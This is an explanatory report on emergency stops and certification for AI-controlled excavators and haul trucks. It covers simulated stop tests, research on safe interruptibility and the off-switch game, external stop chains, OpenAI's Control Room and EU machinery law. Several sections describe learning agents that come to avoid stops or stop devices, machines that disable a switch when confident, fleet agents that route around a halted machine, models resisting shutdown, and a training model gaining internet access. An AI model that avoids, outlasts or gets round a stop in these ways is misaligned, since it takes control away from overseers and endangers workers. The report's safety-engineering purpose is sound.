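A check before the motion begins can't help when the operator closes the area while the excavator is already swinging. In the simulation, a monitor therefore checked the permit every hundredth of a second and stopped the machine when it was no longer valid. The team compared three methods of stopping:

- *Freezing* tells every joint to stay where it is at that instant.
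- A *planned brake* brings the joints to rest along a smooth path. The software tries durations from half a second to eight seconds and takes the first that respects limits on the joints, cylinders, oil flow and acceleration.
- A *planned stop with curl* follows the same kind of path but also curls the bucket back if it has begun to tip.

The simulated excavator carried 1.0 to 1.7 tonnes of soil in four digging conditions. The operator closed the area at one of ten moments, from 0.8 to 17.3 seconds after the motion began. Each method therefore had 40 runs, except the planned brake without curl, which the team tried only at the four latest moments. The figures below are the worst cases.

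| Method | Soil in the closed area | Peak swing torque, as share of limit | Back-swing | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1.23 m³ | – | – | – |
| Freezing | 0.24 m³ | 102% | 24.9° | 6.3 s |
| Planned brake | 0.51 m³ | – | – | – |
| Planned stop with curl | 0.33 m³ | 74% | 0.05° | 2.1 s |

Dumping began 11.3 seconds into the motion. When the operator closed the area before then, no soil fell there with either freezing or the planned stop with curl. All the soil in the rows for these two methods comes from later closures, and some of it was already in the air when the stop began.

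Freezing kept the most soil in the bucket but strained the machine. The upper body and its load can't stop instantly, so the swing drive ran at its limit for up to 3.2 seconds. The arm overshot, then swung back by as much as 24.9 degrees. At an assumed reach of 8 metres, the bucket would travel about 3.5 metres backwards, which could injure a worker who had stepped in behind it.

The planned stop avoided the back-swing but needed more room. Its path covered up to 33 degrees, or about 4.6 metres at the same reach. During freezing, the largest deviation from the frozen position was 15.5 degrees, which suggests that the bucket overshot by no more than about 2.2 metres. Freezing may therefore be the better choice when someone stands in front of the bucket, despite the strain and the back-swing. The planned stop is better when the only concern is keeping soil from landing in a certain place. The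 loaded tests had no person in the bucket's path, so they can't show which method would injure fewer people.

A certifier should accept different stops for different causes. When a person presses a stop button, the machine should move forward as little as it can without tipping over or dropping its load on someone. A withdrawn permit usually leaves time for a gentler stop.

In these tests, the simulated excavator paused while the software computed the stop, which typically took 142 milliseconds. A real excavator swinging at 30 degrees a second would turn another 4 degrees in that time, moving the bucket about 60 centimetres, and some computations will take longer. The stop would then start from a position the software had not planned for. One remedy is to compute the next stop in advance, as the loader's safety filter does. The loaded tests also used scripted proposals instead of a live language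 model, so they measure how well the stops work but not how often such a model would make them necessary.

In all 96 interrupted runs, the controller finished the job after the area reopened, using a new permit and a new motion. While it waited, it held the loaded bucket in the air, which is not a minimum risk condition for anyone underneath. Reopening the area also started the new dumping motion, although the person who reopens an area may not know whether anyone is standing beside the excavator. A real machine should lower its bucket after a short wait, and it needs a deliberate restart, as the waiting trucks did in the Western Australian near miss.

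### How training can work against a stop

Being stopped does not change the rules a conventional controller follows. Reinforcement learning can change a controller's behavior in response to stops, because a stopped machine usually receives no reward. If people stop the machine more often in some situations than in others, it can learn to avoid those situations, even without any wish to survive.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because its owner cares more about the boxes outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, and it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, ignoring travel time, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though nobody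 made a mistake in setting the rewards.

A loader that learned on site could develop a similar bias. If people often stopped it near a footpath, it might learn to avoid the footpath, which would do no harm. But it might also learn to prefer routes where the portable stop devices are out of range. It could learn this without any information about the devices, because those routes would have earned more reward.

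Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't distort what it eventually learns. However often people have stopped it, it should come to act as if nobody will stop it again, so that it neither avoids stops nor seeks them. A stop still works because it temporarily replaces the agent's actions with others, such as braking.

### Why Q-learning and Sarsa differ

Whether an agent is safely interruptible can depend on a small detail of the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a score Q(s, a) for taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move that score towards the reward *r* plus the value of the next situation *s′*. Q-learning values the next situation by the best action available there:

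Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)].

Sarsa values it by the action *a′* that the agent actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′)].

Here α sets how fast the scores change, and γ, which is less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose a loader can reach its pile by a ramp or by a longer road. On the ramp, driving on scores 10 and standing still scores 0, and a supervisor stops the loader there half the time. The longer road, where nobody stops it, scores 7. If we ignore the discount γ and any reward for the turn itself, Q-learning gives turning onto the ramp a value of 10, because driving on remains the best action there. Sarsa averages the 10s and the 0s to get 5, so a loader trained with Sarsa learns to take the longer road.

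Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions. Sarsa is not, but it can easily be made so by having its update use the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

The proof relies on treating the stop as a change of action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test problems for learning agents, likewise describes Q-learning as safely interruptible if the stop overrides the agent's action rather than forcing the agent to stay where it is. The distinction matters when a machine's stop button acts directly on the brakes, because the training software may record that the controller commanded "drive" and the loader stood still. Even Q-learning would then learn that driving on the ramp is not worthwhile, so the record should show "brake" as the action during a stop. The paper also counts policy-gradient methods,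 which are widespread in robotics, among those that are not safely interruptible without modification.

The proof also requires the agent to ignore some stop commands at first, which would be unacceptable on a worksite. The reason is that an agent that always stops in a given situation never learns what it could have achieved there. In one of the paper's formulas, the agent can ignore up to 1/√n of stop commands after *n* visits to a situation, which is one in ten after 100 visits and one in 100 after 10,000. Other settings give smaller shares, but a stop function on a real machine has to work the first time. Training with ignored stops therefore belongs in simulation, and on site the operator has to accept that the machine may learn less.

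A frozen network does not learn from being stopped, but stops can still bias the next version if the manufacturer trains it on field recordings. A certifier could ask how stops are labeled in those recordings and test whether the new version avoids places where people stopped the old one.

In a fleet, the bias can spread from one machine to another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that interruptions may change the joint behaviour learned by a server that controls all the agents. For instance, if supervisors often stop one truck, the server might learn to send that truck's loads by another, including on routes where the supervisors had good reason to limit traffic.

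### The off-switch game

An AI agent that plans towards a goal may have a more direct reason to avoid a stop, since it can't reach the goal after somebody switches it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent's uncertainty about what people want can give it a reason to leave the switch alone.

In their game, a robot considers an action whose value to a human is *U*. The robot has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for a value of *U*. It can switch itself off, for a value of 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, so that the human either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot aims to maximise the value to the human but does not know *U* exactly. Its incentive to wait is

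Δ = E[p(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0},

where E stands for the expected value and p(U) is the probability that the human allows the action. If Δ is positive, waiting is better than both alternatives.

Suppose an excavator is about to dig, and its software estimates an 80% chance that the ground is clear and a 20% chance that it contains a cable. Digging is worth 10 if the ground is clear and −30 if it contains a cable, so digging at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. A human who knows whether the cable is there and never errs would stop the machine only when it is, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The incentive to wait is the difference, 6.

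But if the human makes the wrong choice with the same probability *e* whether or not there is a cable, waiting is worth 8 − 14*e*. That is better than digging at once only if the human is wrong less than 43% of the time.

| Estimated chance of clear ground | Value of digging at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 43% |
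| 99.9% | 9.96 | 9.99 | 0.3% |

A very confident machine therefore has little reason to wait for a person who is wrong even one time in 100. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error differently, with mistakes becoming rarer as the stakes rise, but confidence has a similar effect in their model. Not waiting can be sensible. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

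In the game, a machine defers less when it is more confident, which is a serious weakness for learned controllers. A network that has mistaken a worker for a pipe may be highly confident in its mistake, and the machine would then have little reason to wait even though the worker's safety depends on it. False stops could make this worse, because a machine that learned from site records containing many of them would treat a stop command as weaker evidence that something is wrong.

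Later work supports the main result but shows that the useful range of uncertainty is narrow. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is fallible, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty is too inefficient to be useful. For example, an excavator that asked for permission before every bucket would not save any work.

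A machine also should not trigger its own stop without good reason. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes this requirement in its version of the problem. A fleet agent that lost points for every near miss could get a perfect score by keeping all the trucks parked.

The game also assumes that the machine's goal is to do what people want, but a controller trained to move as many cubic metres an hour as possible has no such goal. Waiting for approval also takes time, which is practical for a digging plan that a person can approve in a minute but not for each movement of a swinging arm.

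Some leading AI models resist shutdown in some experiments. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this evidence is too limited to show how they would act when the stakes are very high. Thorstad also finds that technical methods for making agents accept shutdown can considerably reduce their performance. For heavy machines, it is more practical to build a stop that works whatever the controller has learned.

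### A simple stop chain outside the controller

*Simplex* is a well-established design for this. A complex controller does the work, while a much simpler one, which engineers can check thoroughly, is ready to take over. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. *Runtime assurance* is the general name for designs that supervise an untrusted controller while it runs.

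For a truck, the simple controller may do nothing but brake. At 50 km/h on a dry road, with half a second of on-board delay and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the truck needs 55 metres to stop. The monitor lets the learned controller drive while the road is clear for more than 55 metres, and brakes when the clear distance shrinks to that limit. Engineers need to know the truck's speed, brakes and delay to set the limit, but not how the network works.

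The stop button and the link-loss timer should both bypass the learned controller. Most of today's digging and driving networks couldn't interfere with either, because they can only send joint speeds or steering commands. An AI agent with access to site software is more worrying, because it might be able to change a timeout, a map or a speed limit.

Heydari Shahna and colleagues name Simplex among the earlier work behind supervised fallback, and their own proof shows what an outside stop needs to work. If the monitor checks at least every Δ seconds and the software takes at most δ seconds to compute and install a stop, the stop begins no later than Δ + δ seconds after the operator withdraws permission. This limit depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail on a real site: the position data are correct, the gateway is the only route to the hydraulics, and the software finds an acceptable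 stop.

### Where an outside stop can fail

The search for an acceptable stop succeeded every time in the simulation, but some situations, such as being on a steep, wet ramp, have no good stop. In those cases the monitor has to act earlier, which makes the system more cautious and less productive. Engineers also have to know in advance which situations to avoid.

Stopping in a safer place also requires a more capable fallback. To leave a haul road before stopping, a truck must steer, follow a map and detect other vehicles. If the learned controller does this, the fallback depends on the component that may have failed. Engineers could write a second driving system instead, but the stop chain would then no longer be simple.

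A two-stage fallback is a reasonable compromise. The machine first has a fixed time to reach a better place to stop, along a path the monitor has already checked. If it leaves the path or runs out of time, a plain circuit applies the brakes wherever the machine is. The emergency stop should skip the first stage, because the person pressing it may have seen something the machine has not detected.

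The monitor can measure speed, joint angles and hydraulic pressure with simple sensors of its own, so it can enforce a speed limit or keep the bucket below a certain height even if the learned controller fails completely. Detecting a person in the way is harder. If the monitor gets its list of obstacles from the same network as the controller, it will miss any worker the controller misses, and the 55-metre rule will not trigger. A separate radar or laser scanner that reacts to any solid object, without classifying it, would reduce this risk but would cause more false stops.

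The gateway must also be the only route to the hydraulics. A machine may have others, such as the joysticks in the cab, a manufacturer's remote diagnostic link or a service laptop. Retrofitted excavators need particular attention because their original controls were not designed for a gateway. A certifier should list every device that can move the machine and check that the stop overrides each one.

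Finally, stopping one machine doesn't stop an agent that directs many. Suppose an agent runs 20 machines and a supervisor halts an excavator that is digging too close to a gas pipe. The agent still has the goal of finishing the trench, so it may send a second excavator to the same spot. An all-stop may not be enough, because it halts only the machines under one operator's supervision, and the agent's machines may be split between two operators. The stop therefore has to halt every machine the agent can command and cancel the task on all of them.

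### Halting the agent itself

AI companies have begun to build stops for software agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out how the company contains its most advanced models during research and after release. One tool is Control Room, a central system that tracks research jobs and can stop them. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

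A truck at 50 km/h covers about 486 metres in 35 seconds, before it starts to brake. The excavator in the simulation began dumping 11.3 seconds after it started moving, so it could have emptied its bucket in the closed area long before the model's output stopped.

Each time a job requests more output from the model, the system checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if somebody has stopped the job, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The delay occurs because the system stores recent permissions for a short time to avoid looking them up at every request, and a stopped job can keep using a stored permission until it expires. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

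Two features of the design would suit heavy machines well. The stop works in the infrastructure that runs the model, so it doesn't depend on whether each researcher's program includes a stop function (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). The system also refuses all requests if Control Room itself breaks down, much as a truck that relies on a heartbeat signal may keep moving only for a short time after each signal.

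The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring system has decided to stop the job, so a faster switch doesn't shorten the time before that decision. On 20 September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, a research model gained limited internet access during training. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞.

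Even instantly halting the model's output would not be enough to stop a machine. A software agent can do little without further output, although a program it has already started may keep running. But a truck has momentum, and an excavator can carry out a motion it received several seconds earlier. If the agent sends the heartbeats that keep the machines running, halting its output also stops them, but a malfunctioning agent could keep them moving. If separate site software sends the heartbeats, a supervisor can stop the machines despite the agent, but they may carry on with their last orders after someone halts the agent. Each machine should therefore need both a recent command from the agent and a current permission from the site software, and make its own checked stop as soon as either is missing.

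## How do standards and laws turn these rules into certification?

In the European Union, nobody outside the manufacturer has to check the stop functions of most earthmoving machines before they go on sale, even if the machines are driverless. A brochure may still call such a machine certified, a word that people use for three different kinds of check:

- A *declaration of conformity* is the manufacturer's own statement that the machine meets the rules.
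- *Third-party certification* means that an independent body has examined the design, the machine or the manufacturer's quality system.
- A *site approval* is a regulator's acceptance of a plan for running particular machines at a particular place.

### What ISO 17757 provides

In the 2019 edition of ISO 17757, Clause 16 ("Conformity assessment") can't be more than a few lines long, because the contents list puts it on the same page as three other clauses. Annex I, an optional sample form for showing conformity with each requirement, fills eleven pages. ISO itself does not certify machines.

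A truck manufacturer can supply evidence on brakes, alarms and perception, but not on zone access, training or incident records, which depend on the mine. The manufacturer and the mine operator therefore have to combine their evidence to show that a whole autonomous system conforms. A buyer should ask for the test results behind each entry on the form, since clause 4.2 does not require a figure for the stop delay.

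### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The simplest way to make a standard binding is through a contract. If a mine's order for 20 trucks specifies ISO 17757, delivering a truck that doesn't conform is a breach of contract. Usually only the mine can sue over the breach, so the contract offers little protection to a surveyor injured by the truck.

A code of practice can give a standard legal weight without making it compulsory. Resources Safety, the authority that issued Western Australia's code on autonomous mining, explains that courts may treat the code as evidence of what is known about a hazard and may rely on it when deciding which precautions were reasonably practicable. A mine that followed ISO 17757 instead would have to show that doing so protects people equally well.

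In the EU, a standard can become *harmonised*. The European Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, and the law then presumes that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. ISO 17757 does not seem to have this status. Harmonised standards are European standards, whose numbers begin with EN, and the German standards body DIN lists the 2019 edition under an ISO number without that prefix. A manufacturer should check the Official Journal before relying on this.

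Harmonising ISO 17757 would only partly help, because the standard doesn't cover learning and the presumption of conformity applies only to what a standard covers. Standards that are already harmonised have the same problem. By April 2026, experts had nearly finished comparing about 670 of them with the EU's new machinery law, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The Commission plans to add restrictions where a standard doesn't cover new requirements, such as those on AI.

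A standard can also conflict with the law. ISO is revising ISO 12100, the risk assessment standard that ISO 17757 builds on. At the April meeting, France argued that the draft accepts alternatives to physical guards in cases where the new EU law does not.

### What EU law requires from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it. Dealers may continue to sell machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the directive before that date.

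The directive assumed that every mobile machine had a driver, whether on board, walking alongside or using a remote control. The regulation adds *autonomous mobile machinery*, which has a mode where all its essential safety functions work without permanent operator interaction. Such a machine must either work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. The risk assessment determines whether it needs both. The law therefore allows both the enclosed zones used in mines and the onboard detection used on open sites, but it doesn't specify how reliably the machine must detect people or how quickly it must stop.

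Where relevant, the machine also needs a *supervisory function*, which lets a supervisor monitor it remotely without watching all the time. The only orders the supervisor may give are to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must provide a complete and accurate view of its operation and alert the supervisor to danger. It must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

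This last rule in effect requires a machine to stop when it loses its link, but sets no time limit. Under the regulation, remote-controlled machines must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time, but that requirement does not extend to autonomous machines.

Under the regulation, the supervisor's controls may work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or on a screen. For restarts, this improves on clause 4.2 of ISO 17757, which doesn't require the operator to check that the area is clear. But the condition also covers stopping, so read literally, it would prevent a supervisor from stopping a machine whose cameras had just failed. That can't be the intention, since another section of the regulation forbids anything that impedes the stopping of moving parts. Manufacturers should keep the stop command available at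 all times.

The detailed section on stopping, which includes the emergency stop, does not apply to travel. It covers an excavator's swinging and digging, while a shorter rule on braking covers its driving. The section also requires stop controls to be able to stop related equipment if letting it run would be dangerous. This requirement would suit a site where an AI agent directs several machines, but read literally, it would stop the excavators' arms and not the trucks driving towards them.

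Several requirements are aimed at learned systems. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour, a term the regulation does not define, then:

- it must stay within its defined task and movement space;
- its safety software must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year;
- people must be able to correct it at any time;
- where relevant, it must tell operators in an understandable way what it is going to do and why.

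All machines must also collect evidence of changes to their software or configuration, and keep a log of safety software versions for five years. So if somebody lengthened a link-loss timeout, the change should be recorded.

### Who has to do the checking?

For most machines, the manufacturer assesses conformity, signs the declaration and adds the CE marking. *Cybersecurity Pathways Towards CE-Certified Autonomous Forestry Machines* (Mohamad, Avula and colleagues, 2024) describes the marking as the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU health and safety requirements. The marking alone doesn't show that anyone else has examined the machine.

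Annex I of the European Union's Machinery Regulation lists the products that may need assessment by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products. Products in Part A always need this assessment. Those in Part B need it only if the manufacturer has not fully applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Excavators, dozers and haul trucks are in neither part, and making them autonomous does not change that.

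Two of the six categories in Part A cover products that use machine learning to perform safety functions and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". One category is for safety components sold separately, and the other is for systems built into a machine. For a built-in system, the notified body has to assess only the system itself.

A learned controller therefore requires assessment by a notified body only if the learned part performs a safety function, meaning one that serves to reduce a risk. Detecting a person and stopping the arm is a safety function, but deciding how to dig is not, even though a digging network could kill someone. If conventional devices provide all the protection, the manufacturer may do the assessment itself, even for an end-to-end controller.

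This gives manufacturers a good reason to put a simple stop chain outside the network, but it leaves them to judge whether that chain is good enough to control whatever the network does.

### Does "self-evolving" include a frozen network?

The regulation can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, only systems that keep learning after they are sold are "self-evolving", which is the more natural meaning of the word. This reading also fits the requirement that manufacturers assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, since a network that no longer learns does not evolve.

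On the broad reading, the term covers any system whose behaviour comes from training. Intertek (2025) supports this reading because learned systems are unpredictable whether or not they are still learning. Its examples include pre-trained networks and frozen reinforcement-learning systems. Intertek is a certification company and would gain customers if regulators agreed.

Even so, the purpose of Annex I supports the broad reading. The regulation places a category with a serious potential risk in Part A if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. Both are true of a frozen network that detects people. The narrow reading would also leave the two categories nearly empty, because few manufacturers would let a safety function retrain itself on a building site. But lawmakers could have left out "self-evolving" if they had wanted to include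 all machine learning, so a court might still adopt the narrow reading.

The Commission's official guide to the regulation has not settled the matter. Its expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that by October the drafting group had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions, and that the explanations for autonomous mobile machines were also unfinished.

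The delay is considerable, as the 41-member subgroup on AI safety functions expected its first drafts by 12 January 2026, according to a slide by the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025). The guide will not be binding even when it is finished.

Manufacturers will probably have to choose an interpretation before the regulation applies. Involving a notified body is safer for a network that detects people. An unnecessary assessment takes time and money, but authorities could remove a machine from the market if it lacks a required assessment.

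### What remains of the AI Act for machinery?

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that people be able to monitor a high-risk AI system, override it, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. A safe state is a better goal for heavy machines than ISO 17757's halted state.

However, Article 14 will not apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's annex where most of the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on subjects such as risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply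 by 2 August 2028.

KAN, a German organisation that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes more cautiously that the real effect depends on what the Commission writes. That caution is justified because the new requirements do not exist yet. But machinery has not fallen behind other products, since the AI Act's high-risk rules for products will not apply until August 2028 either.

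The disputed meaning of "self-evolving" also affects whether these future requirements apply. Under the AI Act, an AI system in a product is high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment and the system is either a safety component or the product itself. If "self-evolving" doesn't cover a frozen people detector built into an excavator, and the detector therefore doesn't need a notified body, it probably won't be high-risk either, and the Commission's new requirements won't apply to it.

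The European Union's amended definition of a safety component includes any AI component whose failure endangers people, which probably covers a digging network that moves an excavator's bucket. But the network is high-risk only if the excavator also needs third-party assessment. The Commission has the power, after consulting experts, to close this gap by adding learned motion control near people to Part A of the Machinery Regulation's list.

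### Approving the site in Western Australia

Western Australia's approach focuses on the mine rather than the product. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's code of practice sets out the safety outcomes an autonomous operation should achieve for the regulator to approve its project management plan. It also describes what a mine should consider to demonstrate that the system is safe and performs as designed, and a competent person's role in managing hazards.

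The approval covers the machine's surroundings, such as the haul roads, the entry gates and the people who work there, which an EU assessment of the machine largely leaves out. This is a considerable advantage because maps and procedures contributed to many of the accidents at Australian mines. But a regulator reviewing a site plan is less likely to examine how the supplier trained and tested a neural network. The code also applies only to mines and quarries, so it would not cover the same excavator on a building site in Perth.

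The department wrote the code under a 1994 mining safety law, which the state replaced with work health and safety legislation in 2022. The state's regulator still publishes the code, but a mine planning an autonomous fleet should check which approvals the newer law requires.

### The position in the United States

As far as public information shows, the United States has no federal certificate specifically for autonomous earthmoving machines. The Mine Safety and Health Administration oversees mines, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration oversees most other workplaces, including building sites. Both put most duties on the company running the site. The mine agency's equipment approvals mainly address fire and explosion hazards underground.

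A rule that the mine agency issued in December 2023 required operators of surface mines to write a safety programme for their mobile equipment. On building sites, employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. An inspector can use an industry standard such as ISO 17757 as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard, but this does not make the standard law.

A company can operate an excavator with a learned controller and no one in the cab without first obtaining a federal safety certificate for the controller. Companies can gain experience quickly this way, and they remain responsible for accidents. But the first outside examination of the stop chain may come after someone is hurt.

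### One excavator, two routes

A hypothetical new excavator loads trucks without an operator. One frozen network controls its digging, and another detects people and triggers a stop. A separate circuit receives remote stop commands and acts on the hydraulics. The manufacturer wants to sell the excavator in the EU in March 2027 and to an iron ore mine in Western Australia.

For the EU, the manufacturer first defines the excavator's task and working area and assesses the risks, including foreseeable misuse. It then compiles the technical documentation. On the broad reading of "self-evolving", the people detector needs a notified body, and the manufacturer can choose among three procedures under the European Union's regulation:

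- *Type-examination* means that the notified body examines the design, and the manufacturer then ensures that every unit matches it.
- *Unit verification* means that the body checks each machine individually.
- *Full quality assurance* means that the body approves and monitors the manufacturer's system for design, production and testing.

The manufacturer may itself assess the digging network and the remote stop circuit. The manufacturer then signs the declaration and adds the CE marking, followed by the notified body's identification number. A buyer who sees that number could think the body has examined the whole excavator.

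The assessment of the detector should also cover the path from its output to the hydraulics, since detecting a person is useless if the arm doesn't stop. The remote stop may not get the same attention, so a buyer should ask for measurements of the entire remote stop, including the swing, the radio delay and the longest permitted timeout.

If authorities later doubt that the excavator complies, they can demand its source code or "programming logic". The regulation defines source code as software written in a programming language that people can understand, which doesn't cover the numbers in a trained network. Authorities could argue that those numbers are programming logic, but the law should name trained networks explicitly.

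In Western Australia, the mine has to show that the excavator is safe on its site. It needs the supplier's test results and its own evidence that the remote stop works where the site's radio coverage is weakest and that truck drivers know where the arm will swing. The table assumes that the approval process described in the code still applies.

| | EU | Western Australian mine |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible company | Manufacturer | Mine operator |
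| Main documents | Risk assessment, technical documentation, declaration of conformity | Project management plan |
| Outside assessor | Notified body, for the learned people detector | State regulator, for the operation |
| Evidence on the stop chain | Manufacturer's tests, with no maximum delay in the regulation | Supplier's figures and tests on the site |
| After a model update | Depends on the certificate and on whether the machine is already in use | Mine's change management, and presumably the regulator if the plan no longer fits |

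### What happens after a model update?

If the manufacturer retrains the people detector, excavators it has yet to sell will no longer match the design the notified body examined. The type-examination procedure requires the manufacturer to tell the body about any change that may affect conformity, and the body may have to extend the certificate.

The European Union's regulation requires a new assessment of an excavator already in use after a *substantial modification*. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. To qualify, the change must also require either added protective devices that alter the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength.

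This definition suits mechanical conversions better than software updates. A monthly update that the manufacturer planned from the start is not a substantial modification, however much it changes the machine's behaviour. The original risk assessment must still cover foreseeable changes, but the manufacturer can hardly foresee how a network will behave after training on data that nobody has collected yet. A better rule would require a new assessment whenever an update changes a learned safety function, unless the manufacturer can show that the earlier evidence still applies.

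Retrofits are more likely to count as substantial modifications. A company that fits a learned controller to someone else's excavator will often add sensors and change the safety controls. If these changes amount to a substantial modification, the company takes over the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine, including the conformity assessment.

According to the European Commission, certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, and a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate that covers only AI safety, cybersecurity or both. A similar approach could work for model updates, with the notified body examining only the changed function and its connections to the rest of the machine.

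### Should outsiders assess learned safety functions?

Industry has reasonable objections to compulsory third-party assessment. EUROGIP points out that the Machinery Regulation does not yet have any harmonised standards for AI, so two notified bodies could judge the same detector differently. The manufacturer knows its network and its machine much better than an outside examiner does. If every update has to wait for approval, a company may postpone one that would make the machine safer. Small companies suffer most because they have fewer machines to spread the cost over.

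At the April 2026 meeting, industry stakeholders also questioned how the list of products is drawn up. They told the European Commission that it should balance any additions with a review of which categories it could remove, and they wanted accident studies to establish whether the machine had been at fault. That request is reasonable for saws and presses, which have decades of accident data, but waiting for similar data on excavators controlled by machine learning would mean acting only after people had been injured.

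The main argument for outside assessment is that testing can't establish whether a learned detector is safe enough. A manufacturer can't run millions of failure-free hours before each release, so someone has to decide which simulations to trust and which situations to test. A manufacturer under pressure to deliver has an interest in making choices that favor its own product. The Wilpinjong mine, which rejected collision avoidance until a dozer hit an excavator, shows how self-assessment can go wrong even when no learned system is involved.

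Notified bodies also have such interests, because manufacturers choose and pay them. They may also lack experience with learned systems. Still, a body that examines detectors from several manufacturers can notice a weakness that one company has overlooked, and it must put its own name on the result.

The case for compulsory outside assessment is therefore strong for functions that protect people, and weaker for a network that only affects how full the bucket gets. Full quality assurance is probably the best procedure for manufacturers that update their software often. The notified body examines how the manufacturer selects test cases, decides on releases and withdraws bad versions, so it doesn't have to repeat a full assessment every month. It should also choose some released versions itself and test them on a real machine, with an examiner holding the stop device.
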